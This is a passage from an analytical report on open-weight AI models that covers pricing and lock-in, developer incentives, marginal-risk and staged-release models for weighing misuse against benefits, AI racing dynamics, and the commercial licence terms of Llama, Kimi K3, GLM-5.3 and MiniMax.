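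Their estimate of those later gains assumes that the companies chose profitably. If Meta published Llama out of conviction, or misjudged the business, the method would still estimate a large long-run benefit. They also have some direct evidence that outside developers help: having 100 more of them was associated with the next model scoring about 0.05 points higher on a scale from 0 to 1. But that result comes from 62 pairs of successive models and is significant only at the 10% level, so it is suggestive at best.

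Developers can earn a quicker return from open models by hosting them. Alibaba publishes Qwen models and also charges customers to run them on its cloud. Of the four companies that Jamison and Yu examined separately, only Alibaba showed a clear short-run gain from openness. A developer without a large cloud business has to compete with hosts that may have cheaper machines and did not pay to train the model.

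### When experience keeps a customer

Xu and colleagues ask how open a developer should make its model if it wants to keep its customers. In their mathematical model, a developer sells access to a firm that adapts the model for its own application, and a rival developer enters in the second period. Openness makes adaptation cheaper, which increases use, but it also creates public tools and knowledge that make the rival's model easier to adopt. Meanwhile, the firm's staff learn how the first model behaves, and this experience does not carry over to the rival's model.

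The customer stays if kQ ≥ η, where Q is how much the customer adapted and used the model in the first period, k is how much that experience reduces the customer's later costs, and η is how open the developer made the model. The developer can charge a high or a low fee. A low fee increases Q, so the developer can be more open without losing the customer.

Xu and colleagues name the three resulting strategies Harvest, Defend and Dominate. Their formulas give these results for one illustrative market, in which openness can be at most 1.5:

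| Value of experience (k) | Best strategy | First fee | Openness | Customer in the second period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Harvest | 2.5 | 1.50 | Leaves for the rival |
| 0.20 | Defend | 2.5 | 0.33 | Stays |
| 0.25 | Dominate | 0.5 | 1.29 | Stays |

When experience matters little, keeping the customer is too expensive, so the developer opens the model fully and earns what it can before the customer leaves. When experience matters more, the developer keeps the fee high and restricts openness. When experience matters most, the developer charges little and opens the model up again, because heavy use now makes it harder for the customer to leave later. A generous release can therefore be part of a strategy to retain customers.

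A law that required full openness could backfire in this third case. The developer could no longer keep the customer, so it would return to the high fee. With the numbers in the last row, the customer's first-period adaptation would fall from 5.1 to 3.1 units, while second-period adaptation would rise from 12.9 to 14.1 because the rival's model would be easier to adopt. Xu and colleagues call the result an openness trap when the early loss to society exceeds the later gain. The trap can disappear if customers can reuse their experience with another model.

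Some of the conclusions could change under different assumptions. Xu and colleagues allow only two possible fees and assume that the customer ignores the future when deciding how much to adapt the model. They also hold the quality of the underlying models fixed, which leaves out the cost of training better ones.

### Who pays for the next training run

Suppose a developer spends 500 million dollars on training and earns 5 dollars above running costs on every million tokens. It must sell 100 trillion tokens to recover the training cost. If it publishes the weights, other hosts can charge less because they have no training cost to recover. Competition then pushes the price towards running cost, and the developer may never recover its 500 million, however popular the model becomes. The price may take time to fall, as K3's first day showed, especially while computing capacity is scarce.

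The newsletter Interconnects expects prices for open-weight models to fall to commodity levels across the market, because several companies have to cooperate to deliver each model and all of them have competitors. Low prices are good for customers, but they may leave the models' developers without enough revenue for the growing cost of research. According to Interconnects, these developers may eventually stop trying to match the best closed models and specialise in cheaper ones for narrower tasks.

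*If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) raises the problem that when many separate organisations run a model, data on what people ask and which answers they prefer is scattered among them, where the developer can't use it. This weakens the argument that better future models make up for what a developer gives up by being open. Developers can learn from the modified models that people publish, which Jamison and Yu counted, but a closed developer can also learn from its customers' everyday use.

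The money for training can come from elsewhere. Nvidia can recover it through chip sales and Alibaba through its cloud. A developer can sell its best model and publish smaller ones, as Google does. Governments could also pay, as *If open source is to win, it must go public* recommends. All of these sources depend on the sponsor's continued interest, and a company that publishes weights to weaken a rival has less reason to continue once it takes the lead. Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj (2025), in *Old Moats for New Models*, suggest that the best hope for open AI may be a "rogue" technology giant that chooses openness. A market that thousands of businesses rely on would then depend on one company's choice, which is fairly precarious.

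Open weights also affect investment by closed developers. If being ahead earns a company 100 million dollars a month, a 500-million-dollar training run needs a five-month lead to pay for itself. If an equally good open-weight model arrives after three months, the company loses 200 million dollars, unless switching costs keep its customers from leaving. Lock-in therefore helps pay for frontier models. A company facing such a loss might invest more to stay ahead or stop competing for the lead, and theory alone is not enough to predict which. Slower investment may not bother people who think AI is advancing too quickly, but it would be bad for those who want better models soon.

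### Fewer developers or more

Publishing weights fairly reliably reduces concentration among hosts, since a new host needs hardware but doesn't have to pay for training. The effect on the number of developers is less certain, because dozens of companies can host a model that only one knows how to improve.

Openness is likely to increase the number of strong developers if newcomers can start from published weights instead of training from scratch. For this to work, the published models must be close to the best ones, and licences must let competitors build on them. It also helps if several sponsors with different interests keep publishing, so that customers do not depend on one company's plans.

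Free models could destroy the income of medium-sized developers, while giants pay for training with money from their other businesses. Habibi's theory predicts that both small and large firms may find it profitable to train a new model when the existing open model is modest, but that only larger firms are likely to when it is good. A release that helps thousands of startups build applications can therefore discourage the few that would have trained a competing model.

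A sponsor can also gain influence over everyone who builds on its model. Widder, West and Whittaker (2023) argue in *Open (for Business)* that some large companies use openness to set technical standards and benefit from outsiders' unpaid work. This influence is a bigger problem when each new user makes a product more attractive to others, for example because programmers write more tools for a popular model family. Chen found that in such markets switching costs can turn competition between several firms into dominance by one, and that removing those costs may substantially reduce the risk. Making it easier to switch models would therefore do more to prevent a single developer from dominating than making it easier to switch hosts.

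Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj expect concentration in any case, because established firms control the assets a model needs to be useful. Their argument is persuasive for computing power, because open weights do not make it less scarce. It is weaker for small models a business can run on its own machines.

On balance, releasing weights lowers prices now, but it lowers long-run concentration only if enough independent organisations can still pay for frontier training. If releases stop after smaller developers have left the market, it could end up with fewer developers than if nobody had published weights.

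### Lock-in around the model

Dependence on the tools around a model would matter even if customers could replace the model itself quickly. Many businesses now use agent frameworks, which give a model tools and track its progress so that it can carry out long tasks. An assistant may also store past conversations, a customer's preferences and earlier decisions. If the host keeps these in a format that other hosts cannot read, a customer who leaves has to rebuild them.

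In the earlier example, changing the host of an open-weight model cost 6,000 dollars. If the customer also had to spend 54,000 dollars rebuilding the agent's tools and memory, the total would be 60,000 dollars. The price ceiling would then return to 15,000 dollars a month, so the published weights would have saved the customer nothing.

Interconnects argues that closed developers gain a lot from designing the model, its tools and its hardware together. Some customers will accept dependence on one supplier because the combined product is better. This is different from a supplier making its product incompatible to trap customers, although a product can be both better and incompatible by design.

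Selling several products together also makes it harder for small firms to compete. Farrell and Klemperer explain that when customers prefer to buy everything from one firm, a newcomer may have to offer a full range to win any of them. A company that only hosts models, even at a low price, may lose customers to a cloud company that also provides the agent framework, the database and the security checks.

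Customers can protect themselves by keeping a second supplier ready. In the example with two closed models, preparing the second one would cost 60,000 dollars, which is also the most the company could save on price. Preparation is therefore worthwhile only if it costs less than a full move, for instance because the company keeps its tests and its agent's memory in formats that work with any model, or if the company also wants insurance against losing access.

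Suppliers have an incentive to make it easy for customers to switch to them and hard to leave. Razors are the classic case. Farrell and Klemperer describe how Gillette and its rivals each tried to make blades that fitted other companies' razors, and razors that accepted only their own blades. The equivalent for an AI host would be a tool that imports a customer's stored memory from any competitor, with no way to export it. Klemperer advises policymakers to look particularly carefully at markets where firms choose incompatibility they could have avoided. Retesting is largely unavoidable when a customer changes models, but hosts usually choose whether customers can take their memory with them.

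## Models of whether a release does more good or harm

Most economic models of openness include prices, profits and use, but not the harm that a release might do to people. Other researchers have tried to weigh that harm against the benefits. They start by asking how the world would differ if the developer had kept the weights private.

### Compared with what?

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argue that assessors should judge a release by its marginal risk, with closed models and older tools such as web search as the baseline for deliberate misuse. An open-weight model that accurately describes a dangerous virus sounds alarming, but it adds little if the same description is already on the internet. Their assessment has six steps:

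1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that exist without them.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier misuse studies against these steps and judged six incomplete. Those six might still be right about the danger, but on their own they do not show that open models add to it.

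The method gives different results for different threats. In early 2024 Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, because attackers already had good tools and defenders could use the same models. They judged it considerable for faked sexual images, because people could fine-tune open image models to depict a particular person, and many of those models ran on a phone or laptop. For software flaws, they assumed that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders, so assessors need to revisit that judgement with each generation of models.

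The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a high-level consensus, as of January 2025, on judging openness by marginal risk. But many small increases can add up to a large one. Suppose the yearly chance of a serious attack is 0.1%, and a rule permits any release that raises the current chance by no more than a tenth. Each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. If 25 releases each raise the chance by the full tenth, it reaches almost 1.1%, about eleven times the original, even though every release met the rule.

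Reasoning about marginal risk can also be circular. If two developers have equally dangerous models, each can argue that its own release adds no risk because the other will publish anyway. Each may be right, even though the two releases together cause the whole increase in risk. A developer deciding alone still needs to know the marginal risk, but a government that can bind both developers should also measure the total change in risk from a fixed date.

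Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method offers no way to weigh benefits against risks and does not cover dangers nobody has thought of. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Concordia AI and Z.AI (2026) call for a wider margin of safety, with stricter thresholds for open-weight models because developers lose most of their deployment controls once they release the weights. The proposal is notable because Z.AI itself publishes open-weight models.

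### Waiting for a substitute

People who want a substitute for a withheld model will not all find one at the same time. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, builds a mathematical model around that difference. It compares four policies for a developer that already has a dangerous but useful model:

- **Controlled access:** the developer hosts the model or admits selected users, and can withdraw it.
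- **Defenders first:** selected defenders get the model now, and everyone gets the weights later.
- **Safeguarded open weights:** everyone gets the weights now, with safeguards that a skilled user can remove.
- **Minimally restricted open weights:** everyone gets the weights now, with few safeguards.

Commey divides users into three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies or organised criminal groups, will work hard to find a substitute if they can't get the model. Opportunistic adversaries will misuse a model only if it is easy to get. Defenders are the many separate organisations and volunteers who maintain and protect software.

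If the developer restricts the model, sophisticated adversaries and defenders might find a substitute by stealing the weights, distilling the model, buying access through an intermediary, building their own model or waiting for a foreign release. Commey assumes that each group finds a substitute at a constant rate of λ per year. The average wait is then 1/λ years, and the chance of still having no substitute after t years is exp(−λt).

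A release gives everyone the model immediately. By time t, it has made no difference to people who would have found a substitute anyway. The expected gain for a group is therefore the model's usefulness to that group, q, multiplied by the chance that it would still have no substitute:

gain = q · exp(−λt)

Commey's baseline inputs give these results:

| | Sophisticated adversaries | Defenders |
|---|---|---|
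| Usefulness (q) | 1.10 | 0.95 |
| Rate of finding a substitute (λ) | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Average wait | 1.05 years | 1.43 years |
| Gain from release at six months | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Gain from release at one year | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| Gain from release at two years | 0.16 | 0.23 |

The released model is more useful to adversaries, but they would find a substitute sooner than defenders would. Adversaries have gained more from the release at six months, but defenders overtake them at about seven months and are slightly ahead at one year. Two assessors could therefore use the same inputs and disagree only because one looks further ahead.

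If defenders can find substitutes faster than adversaries, release favours the adversaries. In one of Commey's examples, the model is equally useful to both groups (q = 1), and the rate of finding substitutes is 0.2 for adversaries and 1.5 for defenders. After a year, the release has added 0.82 to the adversaries' capability and 0.22 to the defenders'. A small terrorist group with no engineers might be in this position if the organisations it threatens can easily buy a comparable model.

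Opportunistic adversaries have hardly any other way to get the capability, so a release gives them almost all of the model's usefulness.

These figures measure capability, but a unit of capability may let adversaries do more damage than it lets defenders prevent. If it lets them do about 11% more, the defenders' advantage in the baseline disappears at one year. The actual ratio is hard to know. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that AI can shift the balance between attackers and defenders unpredictably, and cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biology.

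### When attackers would get it anyway

People who favour release often argue that serious attackers will get the capability anyway. Commey uses a model to assess the extent to which that argument holds. For each policy, the model combines the harm, the wider benefits such as privacy and competition, and a one-time penalty for losses that last because nobody can recall the weights. It discounts effects in later years.

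In a simplified version of the model, the case for release grows stronger as adversaries find substitutes faster, because control then prevents less harm. Release becomes better than control once their rate passes a threshold:

λ* = ρθ / (1 − θ)

Here ρ is the yearly discount rate, and θ is the net harm of a release if adversaries could never find a substitute, divided by the harm they would do if they had the capability from the start. With Commey's discount rate of 0.35 and a θ of 0.6, the threshold is 0.525 per year, so release is better if adversaries would take less than 23 months on average to find a substitute.

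If θ is 1 or more, there is no threshold, and control is better however quickly sophisticated adversaries find a substitute, because opportunistic misuse or irreversible losses outweigh the benefits of release. If θ is zero or less, release is better even if adversaries would never have got the capability another way. The argument that adversaries will get the capability anyway is an incomplete case for release because it covers only those who can find substitutes.

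### A head start for defenders

Giving defenders the model first creates a head start only if they finish deploying protection before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy at a rate of μ per year and the public release comes after τ years, the chance of success is:

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − exp(−(μ + λ)τ))

In the baseline, defenders take about five months on average (μ = 2.5). A three-month window succeeds 42% of the time and a one-year window 70%. Even a window with no end date would succeed only 72% of the time, because adversaries sometimes find a substitute first. Commey gives another example, in which defenders take two years on average and adversaries take three months. A one-year window then has an 11% chance of success, and making it longer hardly helps. The length of a window is therefore weak evidence that it protects anyone, and developers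 should also record how quickly the recipients deploy fixes.

In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) examine why defenders need the extra time. An attacker has to find a flaw and write an exploit, while a defender has to find the flaw, write, test and ship a patch, then wait for users to install it. Landolt and colleagues estimated each step's chance of success in a given week with help from different models. They estimate that with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, an attacker needs about 7 weeks on average, and a defender needs about 10 weeks to ship a patch and another 9 to get it to everyone. An attacker who has only the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, needs nearly 12 weeks, so a defender with Mythos Preview ships the patch first on average.

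When Landolt and colleagues modelled attackers and defenders both moving from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, attacks became about a quarter more frequent and defenders ended up only slightly better off. The best policy for Mythos Preview was to give defenders 168 days of exclusive access, which made attacks about a fifth less frequent than under immediate public release. Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to the model, and Mozilla reportedly used it to find and fix 271 flaws in the Firefox browser before the public release.

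The figure of 168 days is fragile. The success rates are estimates from a language model that was given benchmark results and played the role of five security experts. Landolt and colleagues also chose a cost of delay from the range in which a limited window is best, so they partly assumed that result. With one flaw instead of two, the best window falls to 84 days. They assume that attackers cannot get a comparable model during the window, but at Commey's baseline rate, attackers would have a 35% chance of finding one within 168 days.

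Their public release could be hosted access or a download, so the work is more relevant to who should get a model first than to whether to publish its weights. A developer could give defenders a head start and then keep the model closed.

### Safeguards that people can remove

Opportunistic adversaries may not bother to strip out the safeguards on open weights, though Commey assumes that sophisticated adversaries always do. The safeguards are worth having if the harm from the misuse they deter outweighs the trouble they cause legitimate users.

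In the baseline, opportunistic misuse of an unrestricted model lowers welfare by 0.62 units a year. Safeguards deter 62% of this misuse, which prevents a loss of 0.38 units. They also make defenders 13% less effective, which lowers welfare by about 0.20 units if each unit of defensive capability prevents one unit of harm, and they reduce other benefits by 0.06 units. Overall, the safeguards raise welfare by about 0.13 units a year. On this yearly measure, they would not be worthwhile if they deterred less than about 41% of opportunistic misuse.

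Commey assumes that the rate of deterrence stays constant over time, which may overstate how well safeguards work. Concordia AI and Z.AI point out that once one person has made a version without safeguards, it can spread to many others. An opportunist then needs only to find that version. The safeguards might therefore work well in the first weeks and poorly afterwards, unless hosting sites quickly take down modified copies.

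### Which policy comes out best

With all inputs at their baseline values, "defenders first" scores −1.067, just ahead of safeguarded open weights at −1.112. Controlled access scores −1.459 and minimally restricted weights −1.955. The best window is 1.72 years, close to the two-year maximum Commey allowed, and Commey advises against reading it as a recommendation.

To see how much the ranking depends on the inputs, Commey chose a range for each of thirteen inputs and tested 2,048 combinations spread across those ranges. Safeguarded open weights were best in 43.6% of them, defenders first in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimally restricted weights in 6.8%.

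The share for controlled access varies widely across the range of each of these inputs:

| Input | Controlled access best, lowest quarter of the range | Controlled access best, highest quarter of the range |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunistic misuse | 2.5% | 38.2% |
| Extra benefits of release | 31.5% | 6.5% |
| Cost of a disaster in a controlled system | 25.8% | 12.7% |
| Sophisticated adversaries' rate of finding substitutes, relative to defenders' | 25.3% | 12.9% |

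Within these ranges, how quickly sophisticated adversaries find substitutes matters less than the amount of opportunistic misuse or the size of the benefits. How much wider participation adds to defence also makes a large difference. Safeguarded open weights rank first in 26.8% of combinations when it adds little, and in 60.4% when it adds a lot.

Each percentage is the share of combinations in which a policy was best, not the probability that it is best. Safeguarded open weights would have a 43.6% chance of being best only if every combination were equally likely, and nobody has evidence for that. The share for controlled access fell to 7.7% when Commey narrowed the ranges and rose to 32.3% when Commey widened them, almost level with safeguarded open weights at 33.4%. The share for minimally restricted weights was 0.5% with the narrow ranges and 10.6% with the wide ones. In 6.9% of the original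 combinations, the best policy led the next by less than 0.01 units.

In all three sets of ranges, each of the four policies was best for some values. This is good evidence against the claim that logic alone favours release or control, but it does little to help a developer choose a policy for a particular model.

### What the waiting-time model leaves out

Commey acknowledges inventing the inputs to illustrate the model. Nobody has measured how long sophisticated adversaries take to find an adequate substitute, or how much harm comes from attackers who could act only because a release was public. Researchers measure the capability gap between closed and open-weight models, but that gap doesn't include the time an adversary needs to get a comparable model running and use it in an attack.

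A constant rate is a poor fit if substitutes arrive on a fairly regular schedule. If other developers reliably publish a comparable model four months after the original, nobody has a substitute at three months, but a constant rate with the same average wait implies that 53% of people already do. The constant rate therefore understates how effective withholding would be for short delays.

Access is also all or nothing in the model. In reality, an adversary could have part of what it wants, such as a substitute that is good at finding software flaws but bad at breaking into a network.

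Commey assumes that adversaries and defenders find substitutes independently, although one foreign release could supply both on the same day. The assumption doesn't change either group's expected gain, but it overstates the harm. In the full model, harm rises steeply as adversaries pull ahead of defenders, which happens less often if both groups get substitutes together. The assumption therefore makes controlled access look worse than it should.

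The analyst chooses the number that represents catastrophes in the model. The baseline assigns safeguarded open weights an expected irreversible loss of 0.38 units. A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 380 units would produce that figure, and a one-in-a-hundred chance of the same loss would produce 3.8. The best and worst policies are only 0.89 units apart at the baseline, so the larger figure would determine the ranking by itself. The model's result for a possible pandemic therefore depends mostly on the analyst's judgement.

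Finally, Commey assumes that the developer has already built its model and that releasing it does not affect what anyone builds next. But published weights can help other developers build the next model sooner, which would shorten everyone's wait for a substitute.

### When developers race each other

Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel (2026), in *Why Open Source?*, treat openness as a strategic choice in a winner-takes-all race. Each team wants the largest possible lead over its best rival, or the smallest gap behind it. A team that publishes its model gains from outside contributors and a better reputation, but its rivals learn from the model. Publishing benefits the team if it improves the team's position more than its best rival's.

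Suppose three teams have scores of 100, 90 and 60, and any team that publishes gains 5 points. If the last team publishes, the leader learns little and gains 2, so the last team narrows the gap by 3. If the leader publishes, the second team gains 8, so the leader's margin over it shrinks from 10 to 7. Teams that are behind therefore have more reason to publish, which fits the pattern Habibi found in actual releases.

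The model by Mladenovic and colleagues can help predict who will publish. They define social welfare as total scientific progress and do not count harm, so the model cannot show whether publishing does more good than harm.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, adds the risk of catastrophe. Companies in the model compete to be early in building AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A company that speeds up improves its own chance of winning the market, while all the companies share the extra danger. In Gan's baseline, three racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses scientists, with a 75% chance of catastrophe on the way. A common limit on research, set to maximise the companies' joint payoff, would lengthen this to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to 6%.

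Gan proves that complete openness would slow the companies to the pace a common rule would set. If they all publish every capability finding immediately, none can get ahead, so speed no longer helps anyone win. Because they all work from the same frontier, extra research by one company brings everyone's arrival forward and raises the shared danger in the same proportion. The company therefore gives the two the same relative weight as they would have under a common rule.

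Publishing weights falls far short of that. Moonshot released K3's weights after training the model, and the weights do not reveal all the methods behind it. Gan notes that delayed publication gives a company a head start, and that private research gives it a reason to speed up again. Gan leaves out foreign rivals, who would also see the published findings. The leader is also unlikely to choose full openness if Mladenovic and colleagues are right about its incentives.

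Partial openness could still slow the race by making first place less profitable. A contributor to *how do open ai models affect incentive to race*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, suggests that open models probably reduce the profit motive to race. In Gan's calculations, halving the prize for first place from 50% to 25% of what the companies stand to gain lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 49%.

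But partial openness could also make the race more dangerous. A company with a year's lead can use part of it for safety testing. If open weights helped rivals cut that lead to a month, the company might lose first place by taking time to test, while most of the reward for being first would remain.

Open weights might also bring more companies to the frontier, which is good for prices but makes each company race harder in Gan's model. Two companies would take about 28 months, with a 53% chance of catastrophe, while four would take about 15 months, with an 81% chance. These percentages depend on the 75% starting figure, which Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If that figure were 25%, most of the danger would still come from the race, but a common rule would remove 21 percentage points of risk instead of 69, leaving a 3.8% chance of catastrophe.

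## What licences and service terms allow and forbid

In Commey's model, anyone can use a language model once its weights are public. In practice, companies that obey the law must also follow the licence, and some of them need Moonshot's agreement to use Kimi K3 commercially. Customers of closed models accept more conditions.

### Permissive licences as the baseline

The MIT licence lets anyone use, copy, change and sell the software as long as every copy includes the copyright notice and the licence text, and it disclaims all liability. Apache 2.0 requires anyone who passes on a changed version to mark the changed files. It also gives users a patent licence, which ends if they sue somebody for patent infringement over the software.

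A developer that chooses either licence gives up any contractual control over how others use the published version, even if the user is a competitor or an army.

*Latest open artifacts (#24)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) reports that DeepSeek made these licences common among Chinese developers when it dropped its custom licence and released R1 under MIT. In 2026 Google and Meta moved to Apache 2.0, while the leading Chinese laboratories added restrictions. Meta's first model under the new policy was Muse Glimmer, which Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) describes as a 30-billion-weight model for people to run on their own machines. Llama users therefore have a newer open-weight model from Meta, but it is small.

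### Llama's conditions on size, names and conduct

Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) required a company to get a separate licence if its group had more than 700 million monthly users, and Meta could refuse that licence "in its sole discretion". The threshold applied only to user numbers for the month before the model's release in September 2024. The clause therefore restricted only a few companies that were already very large, and a start-up that reached a billion users two years later would still need no permission. Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* has the same threshold.

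Meta's licence for Llama 3.2 requires anyone who distributes the model, or a product that contains it, to display "Built with Llama". It also allows people to use the model or its outputs to train another model, but if they release that model, they must put "Llama" at the start of its name.

Llama also comes with a use policy. For Llama 4, Meta forbids users from passing off outputs as human work or generating fake reviews, and requires them to tell their customers about known dangers. In the same policy, Meta withholds the licence for Llama 4's multimodal models (those that take images as well as text) from companies based in the European Union. Europeans may still use products that other companies build with these models.

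Another clause protects Meta from lawsuits by Llama's users. A company loses its licence on the day it sues anyone on the ground that Llama infringes the company's intellectual property. For example, a newspaper that used Llama to index its archive would have to stop using it before it could safely sue over the training data.

### Conditions on companies that sell access

Moonshot started with a lighter condition. ScanCode LicenseDB's *Modified MIT License* reproduces the Kimi K2 licence, which adds one sentence to the MIT licence. That sentence requires a commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than 20 million dollars in monthly revenue, to prominently display "Kimi K2". Hosts could sell access to K2 without asking Moonshot or paying it.

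The licence for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* keeps the display duty and adds a model-as-a-service clause. Model as a service means giving others access to a language model, or to fine-tuning, in a way that gives them meaningful control over the inputs, settings or training data. The definition excludes finished products that use a model only within specific features, and companies that only pass requests on to somebody else's machines.

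A company in this business needs a separate agreement with Moonshot if its group's revenue from all sources exceeds 20 million dollars in any 12 months. It needs the agreement before using K3 "for any commercial purpose", not only before selling access to it. Internal use and use through Moonshot's own products or its certified hosting partners are exempt from both the agreement and the display duty.

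Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under MIT, then wrote its own licence for GLM-5.3, whose weights came out in August 2026. The licence defines model as a service in the same way, but its revenue threshold is 10 billion dollars, 500 times higher. Companies above the threshold must pass a Z.ai security review, and Z.ai determines its scope and method. Brand and Lambert point out that the licence doesn't define the "affiliates" whose revenue counts, although Chinese law defines the term used in the Chinese version. noze's *GLM-5.3* concludes that the licence works like MIT for any European company of normal size.

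Z.ai had a safety reason to want a security review. Its model card, *GLM-5.3*, reports that the model's hacking ability grew faster than the company expected. On ExploitGym, a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.3 solved 105 of 869 tasks within the shorter time limit, against 29 for GLM-5.2. But the review covers only the largest hosts, which have security staff and reputations to protect, while a criminal group can download the same weights without any review. The clause could still do some good if it led a host with millions of customers to monitor for attacks.

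MiniMax, another Chinese developer, set the most restrictive terms with M2.7. Its licence requires prior written authorisation for any commercial use, which covers any use "primarily intended for commercial advantage or monetary compensation" (MiniMax, 2026). An appendix forbids military use, disinformation meant to cause harm, and several other uses. Brand and Lambert report that the licence for its successor, M3, requires an agreement only above a revenue threshold but still lists prohibited uses. Alibaba, which used to keep its largest Qwen models private, has now published one under a custom licence.

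### A hospital, a start-up and a cloud firm

| Licence | Hospital running the model internally | Start-up selling a finished product | Large cloud firm selling access |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT or Apache 2.0 | No permission | No permission | No permission |
| Llama 3.2 | No permission | No permission, but must display "Built with Llama" | Meta's, if it had over 700 million monthly users at release |
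| Kimi K2 | No permission | No permission; display duty if the product is very large | No permission; same display duty |
| Kimi K3 | No permission | No permission, unless its group also sells model access and earns over $20 million a year | Moonshot's |
| GLM-5.3 | No permission | No permission | Z.ai's, if its group earns over $10 billion a year |
| MiniMax M2.7 | MiniMax's, if the use is commercial | MiniMax's | MiniMax's |

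If the hospital's doctors use K3 to summarise notes for one another, the use is internal and Moonshot does not restrict it. Sending patients letters drafted by K3 is not internal use, because Moonshot counts a use as internal only if no outputs reach third parties. The hospital still needs no agreement with Moonshot, since it does not sell access to models. But a large private hospital can easily take in more than 20 million dollars a month, so on a literal reading of the licence it would have to display "Kimi K3" on its patient website.

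M2.7 is a worse choice for hospitals. A private hospital probably needs MiniMax's authorisation. A public one could argue that it isn't seeking commercial advantage, but the free uses MiniMax lists for non-profits cover only research and education. A hospital in Munich that wanted one of Llama 4's multimodal models couldn't run the weights itself. It would have to buy a product from a company outside the EU, which wouldn't help if it wanted to keep patient data in the building.

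The start-up can build a legal assistant on K3 without asking anyone. If it later lets law firms send their own prompts through an API, it may be selling a model as a service, in which case it needs Moonshot's agreement for both the API and the original assistant once its revenue passes 20 million dollars. By then it has spent years building on K3, so Moonshot can ask for more than it could have at the start. Selling the start-up to a cloud company could trigger the same requirement immediately, because the buyer's revenue and business would count too.

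K3's requirement to display Moonshot's brand also gives a growing start-up a reason to rent the model. A start-up that runs the weights on its own machines must display the brand once its product is big enough, unless it rents K3 from a certified partner instead.

With M2.7, the start-up needs permission from its first sale onward. Programmers were unsure whether writing code with the model also required permission, and in Hugging Face's *license* discussion a user asked whether he could use M2.7 to program a commercial application. According to *Is the Era of Commercial‑Ready Chinese Open‑Source LLMs Ending?* by Old Zhang's AI Learning, a MiniMax representative answered that coding with a self-hosted copy was "absolutely allowed and free", and the company added a clause on permitted uses. That clause allows "personal use", including coding, but an employee who writes code for a company can't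 be certain that it applies.

The newer licences are aimed mainly at cloud firms. The MIT licence lets a cloud firm sell access to GLM-5.2 without paying Z.ai, but the firm must negotiate to sell access to K3. Interconnected, a newsletter, calls K3's 20-million-dollar threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it.

A cloud firm might try to stay outside the clause by passing requests to another host. Microsoft already has such an arrangement with the host Fireworks AI, through which it offers GLM-5.2 on Azure, its cloud service, as *FW GLM 5.2*. A similar listing for K3 would probably need no agreement between Microsoft and Moonshot if Fireworks were a certified partner. However, Microsoft warns customers that data sent to Fireworks leaves Microsoft's systems and is not covered by its commitments on where data stays.

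### Does Kimi K3's licence control its price?

A licence that makes hosts pay for permission can restore some of the developer's power over price. Suppose it costs a host 7 dollars to produce a million tokens of output. Under the MIT licence, competition can push the price down to about 7 dollars. If the host must give Moonshot 30% of its revenue, it needs to charge 10 dollars to keep 7. In general, a revenue share of r raises the lowest sustainable price from the host's cost, c, to c / (1 − r), an increase of 43% when r is 30%.

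Moonshot has asked for about that much. Reuters' *Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over K3 revenue sharing* reported in August 2026, citing three people familiar with the talks, that the company wanted up to 30% of the three cloud companies' revenue from K3 services. The talks were at an early stage, and the parties had not settled how to split the revenue, who could see which data, or how to audit the number of tokens sold. Smaller cloud platforms had already signed similar agreements, and Chinasoft International, a Chinese IT company, had announced one in July without disclosing the split.

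The launch prices seem consistent with Moonshot controlling the market. Most of the seven hosts that Willison found on the first day charged exactly what Moonshot did. One user on the Hugging Face discussion pages for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* blamed the licence and predicted little price competition.

But GLM-5.2 launched in much the same way under the MIT licence. LLM Stats listed three hosts, and the two independent ones charged the same as Z.ai: 1.40 dollars per million input tokens and 4.40 dollars per million output tokens. Hosts may copy the developer's price until they know their own costs and the demand, so uniform prices at launch are poor evidence that a licence is working.

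By 21 November K3's prices had spread out. OpenRouter's *MoonshotAI* page had 29 listings from 20 providers, some of which sold faster versions at a higher price. Ten listings were still at Moonshot's launch price of 3 dollars for input and 15 for output. The others ranged from 0.15 to 4.50 dollars for input and from 9.50 to 22.50 for output.

The ten listings at the launch price handled only about 28% of K3's tokens on OpenRouter. The busiest listing, with 16%, charged 0.28 dollars per million input tokens and 9.60 dollars per million output tokens. The firm in the earlier example, which sends a billion tokens a month and gets 200 million back, would pay about 2,200 dollars a month there, compared with 6,000 at the launch price.

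For many customers, the saving is smaller than the low input prices suggest. Hosts charge less for text they have processed recently, such as the instructions at the start of every request, and on most K3 listings more than 80% of input gets this discount. If 90% of the firm's input qualified, it would pay about 3,600 dollars at the launch price and 2,100 at the busiest listing, a saving of 42%. OpenRouter's *DeepSeek* page also has listings for DeepSeek V4 Pro with very cheap input and more expensive output, so K3 is not the only model priced this way.

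K3 is hard to compare fairly with a model under the MIT licence, such as GLM-5.2. K3 has almost four times as many weights, so fewer companies can host it and each token costs more to produce. The models also differ in age, popularity and speed. For instance, OpenRouter's *Z.ai* page lists a fast version of GLM-5.2 at 2.10 dollars for input, 50% more than Z.ai's launch price.

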